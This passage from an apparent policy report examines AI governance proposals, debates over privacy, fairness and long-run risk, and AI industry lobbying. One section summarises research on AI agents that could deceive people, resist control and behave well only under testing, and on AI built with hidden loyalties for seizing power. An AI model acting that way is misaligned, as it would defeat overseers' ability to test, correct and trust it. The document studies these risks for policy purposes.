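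A good defence of the SRO's narrow remit is that AI companies should not write the rules on privacy or jobs. The narrow remit limits the industry's power as well as the SRO's workload. It becomes a problem if legislators rely on the SRO alone to regulate AI. Graham Steele takes roughly this view in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), and would give SROs a narrow role alongside public oversight.

Concentration of power is harder to leave to others, because the SRO could add to it. A body that can coordinate an industry-wide slowdown gives the largest developers a legal way to decide together how fast to release new products. That might be needed in an emergency, but in ordinary times it could help companies avoid competing. Congress would therefore need to specify when the SRO could use this power and require the agency to approve each use.

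### Competing licensed bodies

Dean Ball's plan for private governance would replace the single SRO with several private bodies. The government would license them, and developers could join one or none. A developer that joined and met the body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Ball would leave civil rights and consumer protection law in place. He wants the bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

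The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. According to Thomas, private governance would counter this by having the government withdraw a body's licence after a serious lapse, which would end legal protection for all its members. Each member would then have a reason to avoid careless fellow members. But Thomas points out that the plan also allows specialised bodies with few members. If a body had only one member, the threat of losing its licence would create no peer pressure.

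California's SB 813 was the first major bill to take up the idea, according to The Dispatch. One version would have had the state's attorney general license the private bodies. By April 2026, the pending bill assigned licensing to a government commission, Thomas reports. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* also stresses the need for public supervision, and finds that private governance "reached its limits quickly" where it operated alone. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his plan, which includes government oversight.

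The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay provoked David Sacks, proposed a compulsory version. In *Regulatory Markets*, they argue that ordinary statutes and court decisions are poorly suited to controlling AI, but that technical standards bodies should not make the value judgements involved. Under their scheme, the government sets the required results, and companies must buy oversight from one of several licensed private regulators, which compete to find the best way of achieving them. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act closely resemble these regulators.

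Thomas objects that the government would have to run its own tests to find out whether the private regulators were doing their job, which would duplicate much of their work. How serious this problem is depends on the type of harm. If the government wanted fewer crashes by self-driving cars, it could count the crashes under each regulator and withdraw the worst one's licence. It couldn't do that with catastrophes, because a careless regulator might approve dangerous models for years before one of them caused a disaster.

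## The argument that privacy and fairness rules crowd out power and long-run risk

Whoever writes the rules for AI also has to decide what they should cover. Some critics think policymakers have put so much effort into privacy and fairness that they have little left for the concentration of power or long-run risk. Others complain that talk of human extinction has drawn attention away from the people AI systems already harm.

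### The argument in steps

The case against the focus on privacy and fairness runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators have limited time, so a hearing on one AI problem often replaces a hearing on another.
2. Engineers can turn privacy and fairness into technical checks, which companies can pass without giving up much.
3. A system that passes the checks looks acceptable to customers, journalists and legislators.
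4. Nobody then asks who owns the system, who controls it, or whether anyone should have built it.

Facial analysis software is the usual example. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's "Gender Shades" (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Engineers knew how to fix this, and Microsoft was soon advertising facial recognition that worked better across skin tones. But a police force with better software can also track black people more reliably. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's "Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer" (2019) quotes the technologist Nabil Hassein, who questioned whose interests that would serve.

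*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) suggests why some harms attract more technical work than others. Companies have to obey existing discrimination law, and offensive answers put customers off. Hateful sentences are also easy to spot in a model's output, so researchers can build tests for them and publish their progress. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer these reasons largely as their own impressions, and the harms they consider neglected are addiction and loss of skills. But the reasoning also applies to concentrated power, because no single chatbot answer could reveal that the chatbot's owner controls too much of the market.

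Fairness is harder to test than the argument implies, because it has many mathematical definitions. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) calls the term "bias" ambiguous at best for engineers, and unworkable at worst. Suppose that 50 out of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, but only 30 out of 100 from another, and that a bank's software predicts perfectly who they are. If the bank lends to exactly those people, it passes a test of equal error rates, because it makes no mistakes about either group. But it fails a test of equal approval rates, because it approves 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. A company that can choose its own definition will probably choose one that its software meets.

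*A Mulching Proposal* (2019) satirizes the third step, in which passing the checks makes a system look acceptable. The paper describes an algorithm that selects elderly people to grind into food. Its fictional researchers run standard audits, improve the algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency, and declare the result more ethical. In reality, other laws besides fairness rules would apply to such a machine, but the satire is a fair criticism of companies that treat an audit as a complete moral assessment.

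Only the first step depends on scarce attention. The next two describe false reassurance, which could mislead even a legislature with unlimited time.

### Bias as a diversion from power

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known version of the argument in "The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence" (2018). They accept that bias is real but object to treating it as a computing problem, because it has social causes that better code cannot remove. They argue that fixing it can even do harm, since adding more minority faces to a database helps perfect a tool of surveillance. Their most serious worry is that trying to fix bias keeps people from asking whether to build these systems at all.

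Greene and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven prominent statements of AI values published between December 2015 and May 2018. Their sources included OpenAI, academics, human rights groups and a partnership of large technology companies. All seven treated design decisions as ethical matters, but none gave business decisions the same scrutiny. The academic-led Montreal Declaration raised the concentration of power and wealth in a few AI companies as a problem, but the principle it then proposed called for developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination.

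None of the seven offered "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, drafted by human rights groups, came closest by saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk to people's rights was too high. Axon, which makes police equipment, set up an ethics board that could not veto its plans.

This is good evidence that the statements left out ownership and control, but weaker evidence of why. Greene and colleagues had no access to the discussions in which these groups chose their members and subjects. People who write about ethical design may leave out ownership because they expect competition law to handle it. An agenda can also narrow without corporate influence, as when scientists discussing genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975 kept mainly to laboratory safety. And the seven documents were statements of principle, so they cannot show what legislators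 would have done without them.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, called the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress" in its 2025 report. It complains that the best-known accounts of AI risk, which concern either "technically framed bias" or existential risk, are often remote from people's material lives. It would rather campaign on data centres and on software that uses intimate personal details to set prices and wages. It also argues that a third story, that AI's present course is inevitable, makes that course hard to contest.

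AI Now objects to treating bias as a purely technical problem, which is different from objecting to laws against discrimination. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* makes a similar argument. It adopts the maxim that people should ask how AI "shifts power" instead of whether it is good or fair, and advises product managers to broaden what they count as work on bias. So most of these critics want fairness rules that go further.

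### Seizure of power and gradual loss of influence

Recent work describes more extreme concentrations of power. "AI-Enabled Coups" (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) notes that anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary by doing their jobs. A head of state could replace them with systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty to itself into systems that an army later buys. Or a small group could keep for its own use an AI that plans and hacks far better than anyone else's.

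A military AI with a hidden loyalty could treat every ethnic group alike and keep personal data secure, so privacy and fairness checks would not detect the loyalty.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence more slowly, without any plot. Governments depend on people's work and taxes, and companies depend on workers and customers, so both have reasons to take people's interests into account. If AI did most of the work, those reasons would weaken. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues similarly argue in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2023) that an AI system has no reason to scheme for influence that people give it willingly. Companies and armies that keep paying people to check an AI's decisions may lose to rivals that don't.

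A regulator that tests products one at a time would struggle to notice this, because every system could pass while people's influence declined overall. Both scenarios are forecasts, however, and they describe risks that privacy and fairness rules would miss without depending on those rules having caused the neglect. To prove crowding out, someone would still have to show that legislators would have dealt with these risks if they had not been focused on privacy and fairness.

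### Advanced systems that existing rules miss

Researchers who say that rules fail to cover advanced AI mostly make a weaker claim than the crowding-out argument requires. Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that governance initiatives "barely address autonomous systems". They also criticised governments for leaving out military systems and systems still in development. But they described discrimination and misinformation as already evident harms, and said that the choice between present and future risks was "not a question of either/or".

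*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI agents that plan over long periods may have an incentive to deceive people and resist control. A capable enough agent could behave well during testing, so tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, and more legislative time would not solve this problem by itself. The paper proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Testing is much better suited to finding bias in software that ranks job applicants, because that software has no comparable incentive to hide it. A legislature that learned to regulate AI by writing rules on bias might therefore rely too heavily on tests, though the paper does not make that argument.

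The European Union's AI Act has gaps of a different kind. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns ESM3, a protein-design model that could also make biological weapons easier to develop. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce such dangers, for example by restricting who can use the model. ESM3 seems to fall outside that category because the Act is ambiguous and the European Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly. Nothing suggests that work on privacy or fairness caused this drafting problem.

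*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) criticises the same law for its treatment of both frontier risks and fairness. It argues that frontier models bring "unknown unknowns" that ordinary risk calculations can't handle, and that the Act's risk categories reflect existing power structures and often miss harm to marginalised people. If the law serves both concerns badly, it is hard to argue that one has benefited at the other's expense.

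The AI Act does at least cover both frontier models and unfair decisions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes it as a two-tier system, with special duties for the most capable models and separate rules for particular uses, such as deciding who gets access to education.

In the United States, the most developed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is about catastrophic risk and mostly leaves discrimination to other laws. It is therefore hard to argue in 2026 that fairness has kept long-run risk off the agenda. The complaint about power is easier to defend, because neither that bill nor the White House accord limits how much of the industry one company can control.

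### Replies from advocates of privacy and fairness rules

Advocates of privacy and fairness rules can reply that these rules already limit power. A company that knows what people earn, where they go and whom they talk to has power over them. A data minimisation rule reduces that power by restricting what data the company can collect and how it can reuse it. On this view, privacy law and competition law are parts of the same programme. According to Tech Policy Press, AI Now's 2025 proposals put data minimisation rules alongside strong antitrust enforcement, outright bans on the worst abuses, and testing before release.

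Enforcing these rules has also led regulators to ask whether a company should have a system at all. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' photos, after it misled users about the technology. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and the FTC said that false matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Better accuracy might have saved the system, but the FTC went further than requiring improvements, and in December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

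However, privacy law can strengthen large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023) that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement of Europe's data protection law began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The law may have reduced companies' power over individuals while increasing the largest companies' power over the market, which is a good reason to pair it with competition law.

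Privacy and fairness rules also protect people from harms that AI already causes. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shop's security video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. A rule against arresting people on such evidence alone would have helped him, and the case for that rule does not depend on forecasts about future AI. Someone who thinks long-run risks are far larger can still want more work on those risks, but should not treat Williams's arrest as a distraction.

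Finally, enforcing rules on present harms may prepare regulators for later ones. A regulator that investigates biased software has to obtain a company's records, hire people who understand them, and defend its findings in court. The FTC is now using its old consumer protection powers to investigate safety incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Some sceptics agree. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema*, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but says researchers can reduce even that risk by tackling more tangible problems.

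The legal skills probably transfer better than the technical ones. A statistician who can compare rejection rates between men and women may not know how to find a hidden loyalty in a military AI.

### The reverse charge

Many researchers in AI ethics think the reverse, that attention to extreme risks crowds out privacy and fairness. Two public statements drew wide attention to extreme risks in 2023. In March, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. In May, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

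Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The journal *Nature* followed in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute republished the editorial's central paragraphs, which contain two objections.

One objection to doomsday talk about AI is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. Another is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, AI Now's director, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Her point is about the power to set the agenda. Legislators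 worried about a future superintelligence will consult the people who build frontier models, whereas legislators worried about software that wrongly cuts off benefits might consult the people who lost them.

Data & Society objected that catastrophic predictions obscured how few private actors could determine the direction of AI. It criticized the letter calling for a pause for assuming that the industry should set its own benchmarks. A year later, BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argued that catastrophe "sells too well" and that misinformation and privacy hazards look inconsequential next to human annihilation.

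Some critics also doubt that the people who warn of extinction mean it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. This is a reasonable challenge to chief executives but not a decisive one, because they might expect less careful rivals to carry on, or might fear systems that are still several years away. It also has little force against the many signatories who were academics and had no data centres.

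Some evidence fits *Nature*'s claim that doomsday talk helps companies avoid regulation. The Trump administration has defended light rules by pointing to a race with China, although that race appeals mainly as a way to gain wealth and military strength. But David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get more regulation. Warnings of disaster can evidently be used to argue for or against regulation, so on their own they are weak evidence of what a company wants.

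Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editorial seemed to assume, "absurdly", that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a rough guide they used commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year make roughly one accident per 10 million flights. They thought the acceptable risk of human extinction should be lower still, and that *Nature* could not possibly have shown that the risk from AI was that small. This is a strong answer to anyone who dismisses extinction risk, but a weaker answer to the complaint about displacement, because it is harder for a small agency to police two subjects than for a magazine to cover them.

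Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* responds to the researchers Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, who accuse AI safety advocates of distracting from harms such as algorithmic bias. The article, written by a member of the safety community, says that safety groups' spending on advocacy is tiny compared with that of technology companies, which lobby against both ethics and safety rules. That is a good reason for the two groups to cooperate, though they could still compete for whatever attention the companies' lobbyists leave them.

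### Privacy and safety as tools against oversight

A company can resist regulation by using whichever of privacy, fairness or safety is getting attention. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that AI companies can use protective technology to avoid existing rules and influence future ones. It draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu's study of how the makers of file-sharing networks designed their software to get around copyright law.

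For example, a company could use patients' records to generate records of imaginary patients, then train its product on those. If privacy law covers only information about identifiable people, the company can argue that it needs nobody's consent to use the invented records. Yew and Judge also cite Google's response to a draft of the AI Act that would have given regulators access to training data. Google wanted developers to prioritise privacy-enhancing technologies, and said this would make it difficult to give regulators direct access. The patients may be better protected, and Google's technical point may be right, but in both cases the privacy argument leaves outsiders with less control over what companies do.

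Safety tests can serve a similar purpose. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but describe the science of testing as "nascent" when legislators propose binding rules. In 2024 Dario Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Both positions can hold, because a test may be good enough to prompt caution and still too rough to write into law. But a company that believes its tests are rough should also be less confident when its own model passes them.

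Yew and Judge warn that legislators who see only the protective purpose of these techniques may overlook their use in limiting regulation. They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people. The warning applies to both sides of the debate over priorities, since companies can use privacy to keep regulators away from their data and safety to keep them from writing binding rules.

### A fixed stock of attention

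Critics who say that privacy and fairness crowd out other AI issues, and critics who say the same of extinction risk, both assume that policymakers have a fixed amount of attention for AI. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post, says openly that people have only so much attention to give to AI, and that lawyers who draft a bill to prevent extinction may neglect to include provisions on current harms.

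Suppose a committee holds 12 hearings a year on AI: eight on privacy and fairness, two on the power of large companies and two on long-run risk. If 12 is the limit, a ninth hearing on privacy and fairness has to replace one on power or long-run risk. But after a scandal the committee might take time from farming or transport and hold 20 hearings on AI, with 14 on privacy and fairness and three on each of the other subjects. The share of hearings on power and long-run risk would fall from 33 to 30 per cent, but their number would rise from four to six. Someone who looked only at shares would conclude that privacy and fairness had crowded out the other two subjects, even though each had received more hearings than before.

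The premise is more plausible for some resources than for others. A committee can add hearings fairly easily, and according to Noema, talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, though this may backfire. Specialist staff are harder to find. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* asks how the EU's AI Office will divide its "scarce resources". Officials working on one company's model have less time for others.

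The premise that attention is fixed applies to both sides. If it is true, work on privacy and work on long-run risk each take time from the other, and the disagreement is over which deserves more. If attention can grow, both sides have a much weaker case that the other's work displaces their own.

The worry about false reassurance would remain in either case. Spending less time on fairness would not help a legislator who mistakes a fair system for an acceptable one. It would help more to require a separate decision on whether a police force should have facial recognition at all, before anyone measures its accuracy.

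## How far AI companies have shaped the rules

AI companies openly try to influence AI policy. It is harder to tell how often they succeed, because much of the lobbying is private and legislators sometimes do what a company wants for their own reasons. Researchers have looked for evidence in interviews, news reports and companies' comments to government agencies.

### Studies of industry influence

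Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
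| Academic capture | 10 | Funding the university labs that policymakers consult |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials adopting the views of a chief executive they admire |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Contributions to election campaigns |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stalling the work of a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |
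| Private threats | 0 | Warning an official of a lawsuit |

The experts disagreed about the revolving door between government and AI companies. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Some didn't think such moves were a major problem yet, while others expected many more once AI rules were in force.

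Most of the experts did not believe industry had captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of those three said barriers to entry were irrelevant to "billion-dollar training runs".

These are informed opinions rather than measurements. Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew, and did not approach anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer. The list may also have prompted some answers, since an expert who has just read "agenda-setting" is more likely to mention it.

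*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, hyping technology and ethics washing, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Companies and officials most often justified these practices by saying that regulation stifles innovation, an argument that appeared in 16 of the articles.

The number 249 doesn't show how often companies changed policy, because many of the mechanisms are channels of influence that a company can use without changing any policy. Others aren't attempts to influence a regulator. For example, disregarding existing laws was among the most frequent mechanisms, but a company that trains a model on pirated books may break copyright law without persuading any official. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that it does not measure how much capture occurs.

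The choice of articles also affected the findings. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters, from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles researchers had shared but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because journalists can't report meetings they never hear about, and they write a lot about summits, where executives and ministers make speeches about innovation.

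Two researchers labelled each of the 100 articles separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. The study is therefore good evidence that a wide range of tactics exists, but weak evidence about which are most common or whether they work.

The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten American agencies. They removed very short comments, near-duplicates and attached reports, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to extract the sources each cited.

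Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to them.

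Businesses' own work made up 16 per cent of the research they cited, compared with about 40 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as earlier research on public health had found. However, most of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed.

These results count against the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. But citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes its own safety tests may give an agency unpublished information and have nothing to cite. Removing attached reports may also have hidden some of the companies' evidence. The study also did not measure what agencies did with the comments they received. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence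 on final rules, though one study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the rule.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In early 2024, only four of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed identified donations as an important channel of influence, but another correctly predicted that they would become one.

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

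The newer companies are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter it spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia, and OpenAI spent about $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Both are still well behind Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

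These figures come from federally required lobbying reports, which list the subjects a company lobbied on but not what it asked for. A reader therefore can't tell whether a company spent money to strengthen a bill or to defeat it. Meta's total also covers all its lobbying, not only on AI.

Election spending is better evidence of what the donors want. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and two networks of them have taken opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future favours lighter regulation. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Public First supports AI safety rules, and its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic,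 according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Political groups on opposing sides of AI regulation fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and that groups favouring safety rules, some funded by Anthropic, spent $19 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

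There is little good evidence that Leading the Future's spending decided the primary. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that Lasher was already the favourite and that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. Bores lost despite $19 million in spending on his side. Leading the Future gained little on policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

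The spending could still have worked as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Before the vote, Bores said the attacks would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI, Fortune (2026) reported. If a state senator in Ohio drops an AI bill because of the Manhattan race, Leading the Future's spending will have had its intended effect, but election results won't show it.

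By late October the two networks had become more cautious. Sledge (2026) analysed their election filings for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules. If so, the official filings don't fully show where the money went.

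*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed in November lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it has an interest in saying so, and the candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

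Spending shows how hard a company tried to shape a law, so the better test of its influence is to trace its demands through to the final text. To identify regulatory capture, Carpenter and Moss would look for a shift away from a stated public interest and for deliberate industry action that plausibly caused the shift.

In 2022 OpenAI argued that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. Billy Perrigo reported this in *TIME* in June 2023, in "OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation", using documents obtained from the European Commission. Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation while the company lobbied to soften this law, though wanting regulation is consistent with disliking a particular version of it. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.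 But it gave developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products, separate duties, including assessing and reducing risks.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose advisers and shareholders included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned that O had lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral. Another interviewee said that 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

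The three governments mostly lost, as the final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, backed by fines. However, only models with "systemic risk" have to undergo risk assessments, and the Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of smaller models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

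The final text is better for industry than the Parliament's text but worse than what the three governments wanted, so whether the case looks like capture depends largely on which of the two it is compared with. The final text is also easy to defend on public-interest grounds, since it puts the most demanding duties on the models most likely to cause a disaster. The French government might have protected Mistral without any lobbying, because it wanted a national champion in AI. Mistral's lobbying shows that the company meant to influence the rules, but nobody has published evidence that it changed France's position.

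Critics may have a stronger case with the code of practice, which tells developers how to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, governments and civil society groups. The first draft, which the Commission published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that they could choose to consider. Birhane and colleagues cite this kind of change as an example of dilution, and say that protections for human rights became optional.

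The drafts show a clear policy shift and when it happened. Companies had complained loudly about the code, and their pressure may explain the change. But the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate against job applicants just as well as a large one. The drafters may have found that argument convincing on its own. Telling the two explanations apart would require the companies' comments on each draft and the drafters' reasons for the change.

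The final code, published in July 2025, made it compulsory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, so it is too strong to call those rights "optional" in the final version. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that not every company thought the code served its interests.

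### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California has the best-documented case because the state publishes every version of a bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In July Anthropic wrote to Wiener asking for major changes. It wanted him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to have the state penalise developers for causing a catastrophe rather than for taking inadequate precautions.

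In August the legislature amended the bill to remove the new agency and the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had demanded these changes in writing a few weeks earlier, and Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments addressed the core of the company's concerns. This evidence meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement for industry action about as well as any could.

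The amendment did not necessarily harm the public. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should judge companies by results. One objection is that a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims and may exceed what the company can pay. Someone who agrees with Anthropic will see the amendment as good advice, while someone who finds the objection more convincing can reasonably call it weak capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the amended bill would still have been stricter than no law.

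Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill in September. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it, but so had several Democratic members of Congress and some academics, and Elon Musk had supported it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, that is an argument for broader regulation, but it might also have been an excuse for protecting an industry that matters to California's economy. No public record shows what persuaded Newsom, so the evidence that companies caused the veto is much weaker than the evidence that they caused the amendments.

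Newsom asked a group of experts for advice and, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, signed SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic had backed. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement shortly before passing the bill. AI companies had often objected to compulsory audits. OpenAI had also asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of the state's own rules. The final law allows something similar, but only for incident reports and only where the state has approved the federal rule.

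Removing the audits probably hurt the public, because outsiders now have fewer ways to check whether a company follows its published framework. The timing suggests that companies caused the removal, but does not prove it. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill, and might have removed the audits without being asked. A letter from a company requesting the deletion, or a message from the governor's office making it a condition of signing, would help to decide between these explanations.

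### The campaign to override state laws

After California, many AI companies turned to Washington. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws, along with a voluntary partnership between the companies and the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* and called for a federal transparency standard instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add preemption to a defence bill.

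On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Under the order, states with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

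Birhane and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they describe it as a ban on state AI regulation. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the states' laws remained in force unless a court blocked them or Congress overrode them. The administration could still pressure state legislators. Early in 2026 the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, Axios reported. Fiefia campaigned against the influence of AI money and won a state Senate contest in June.

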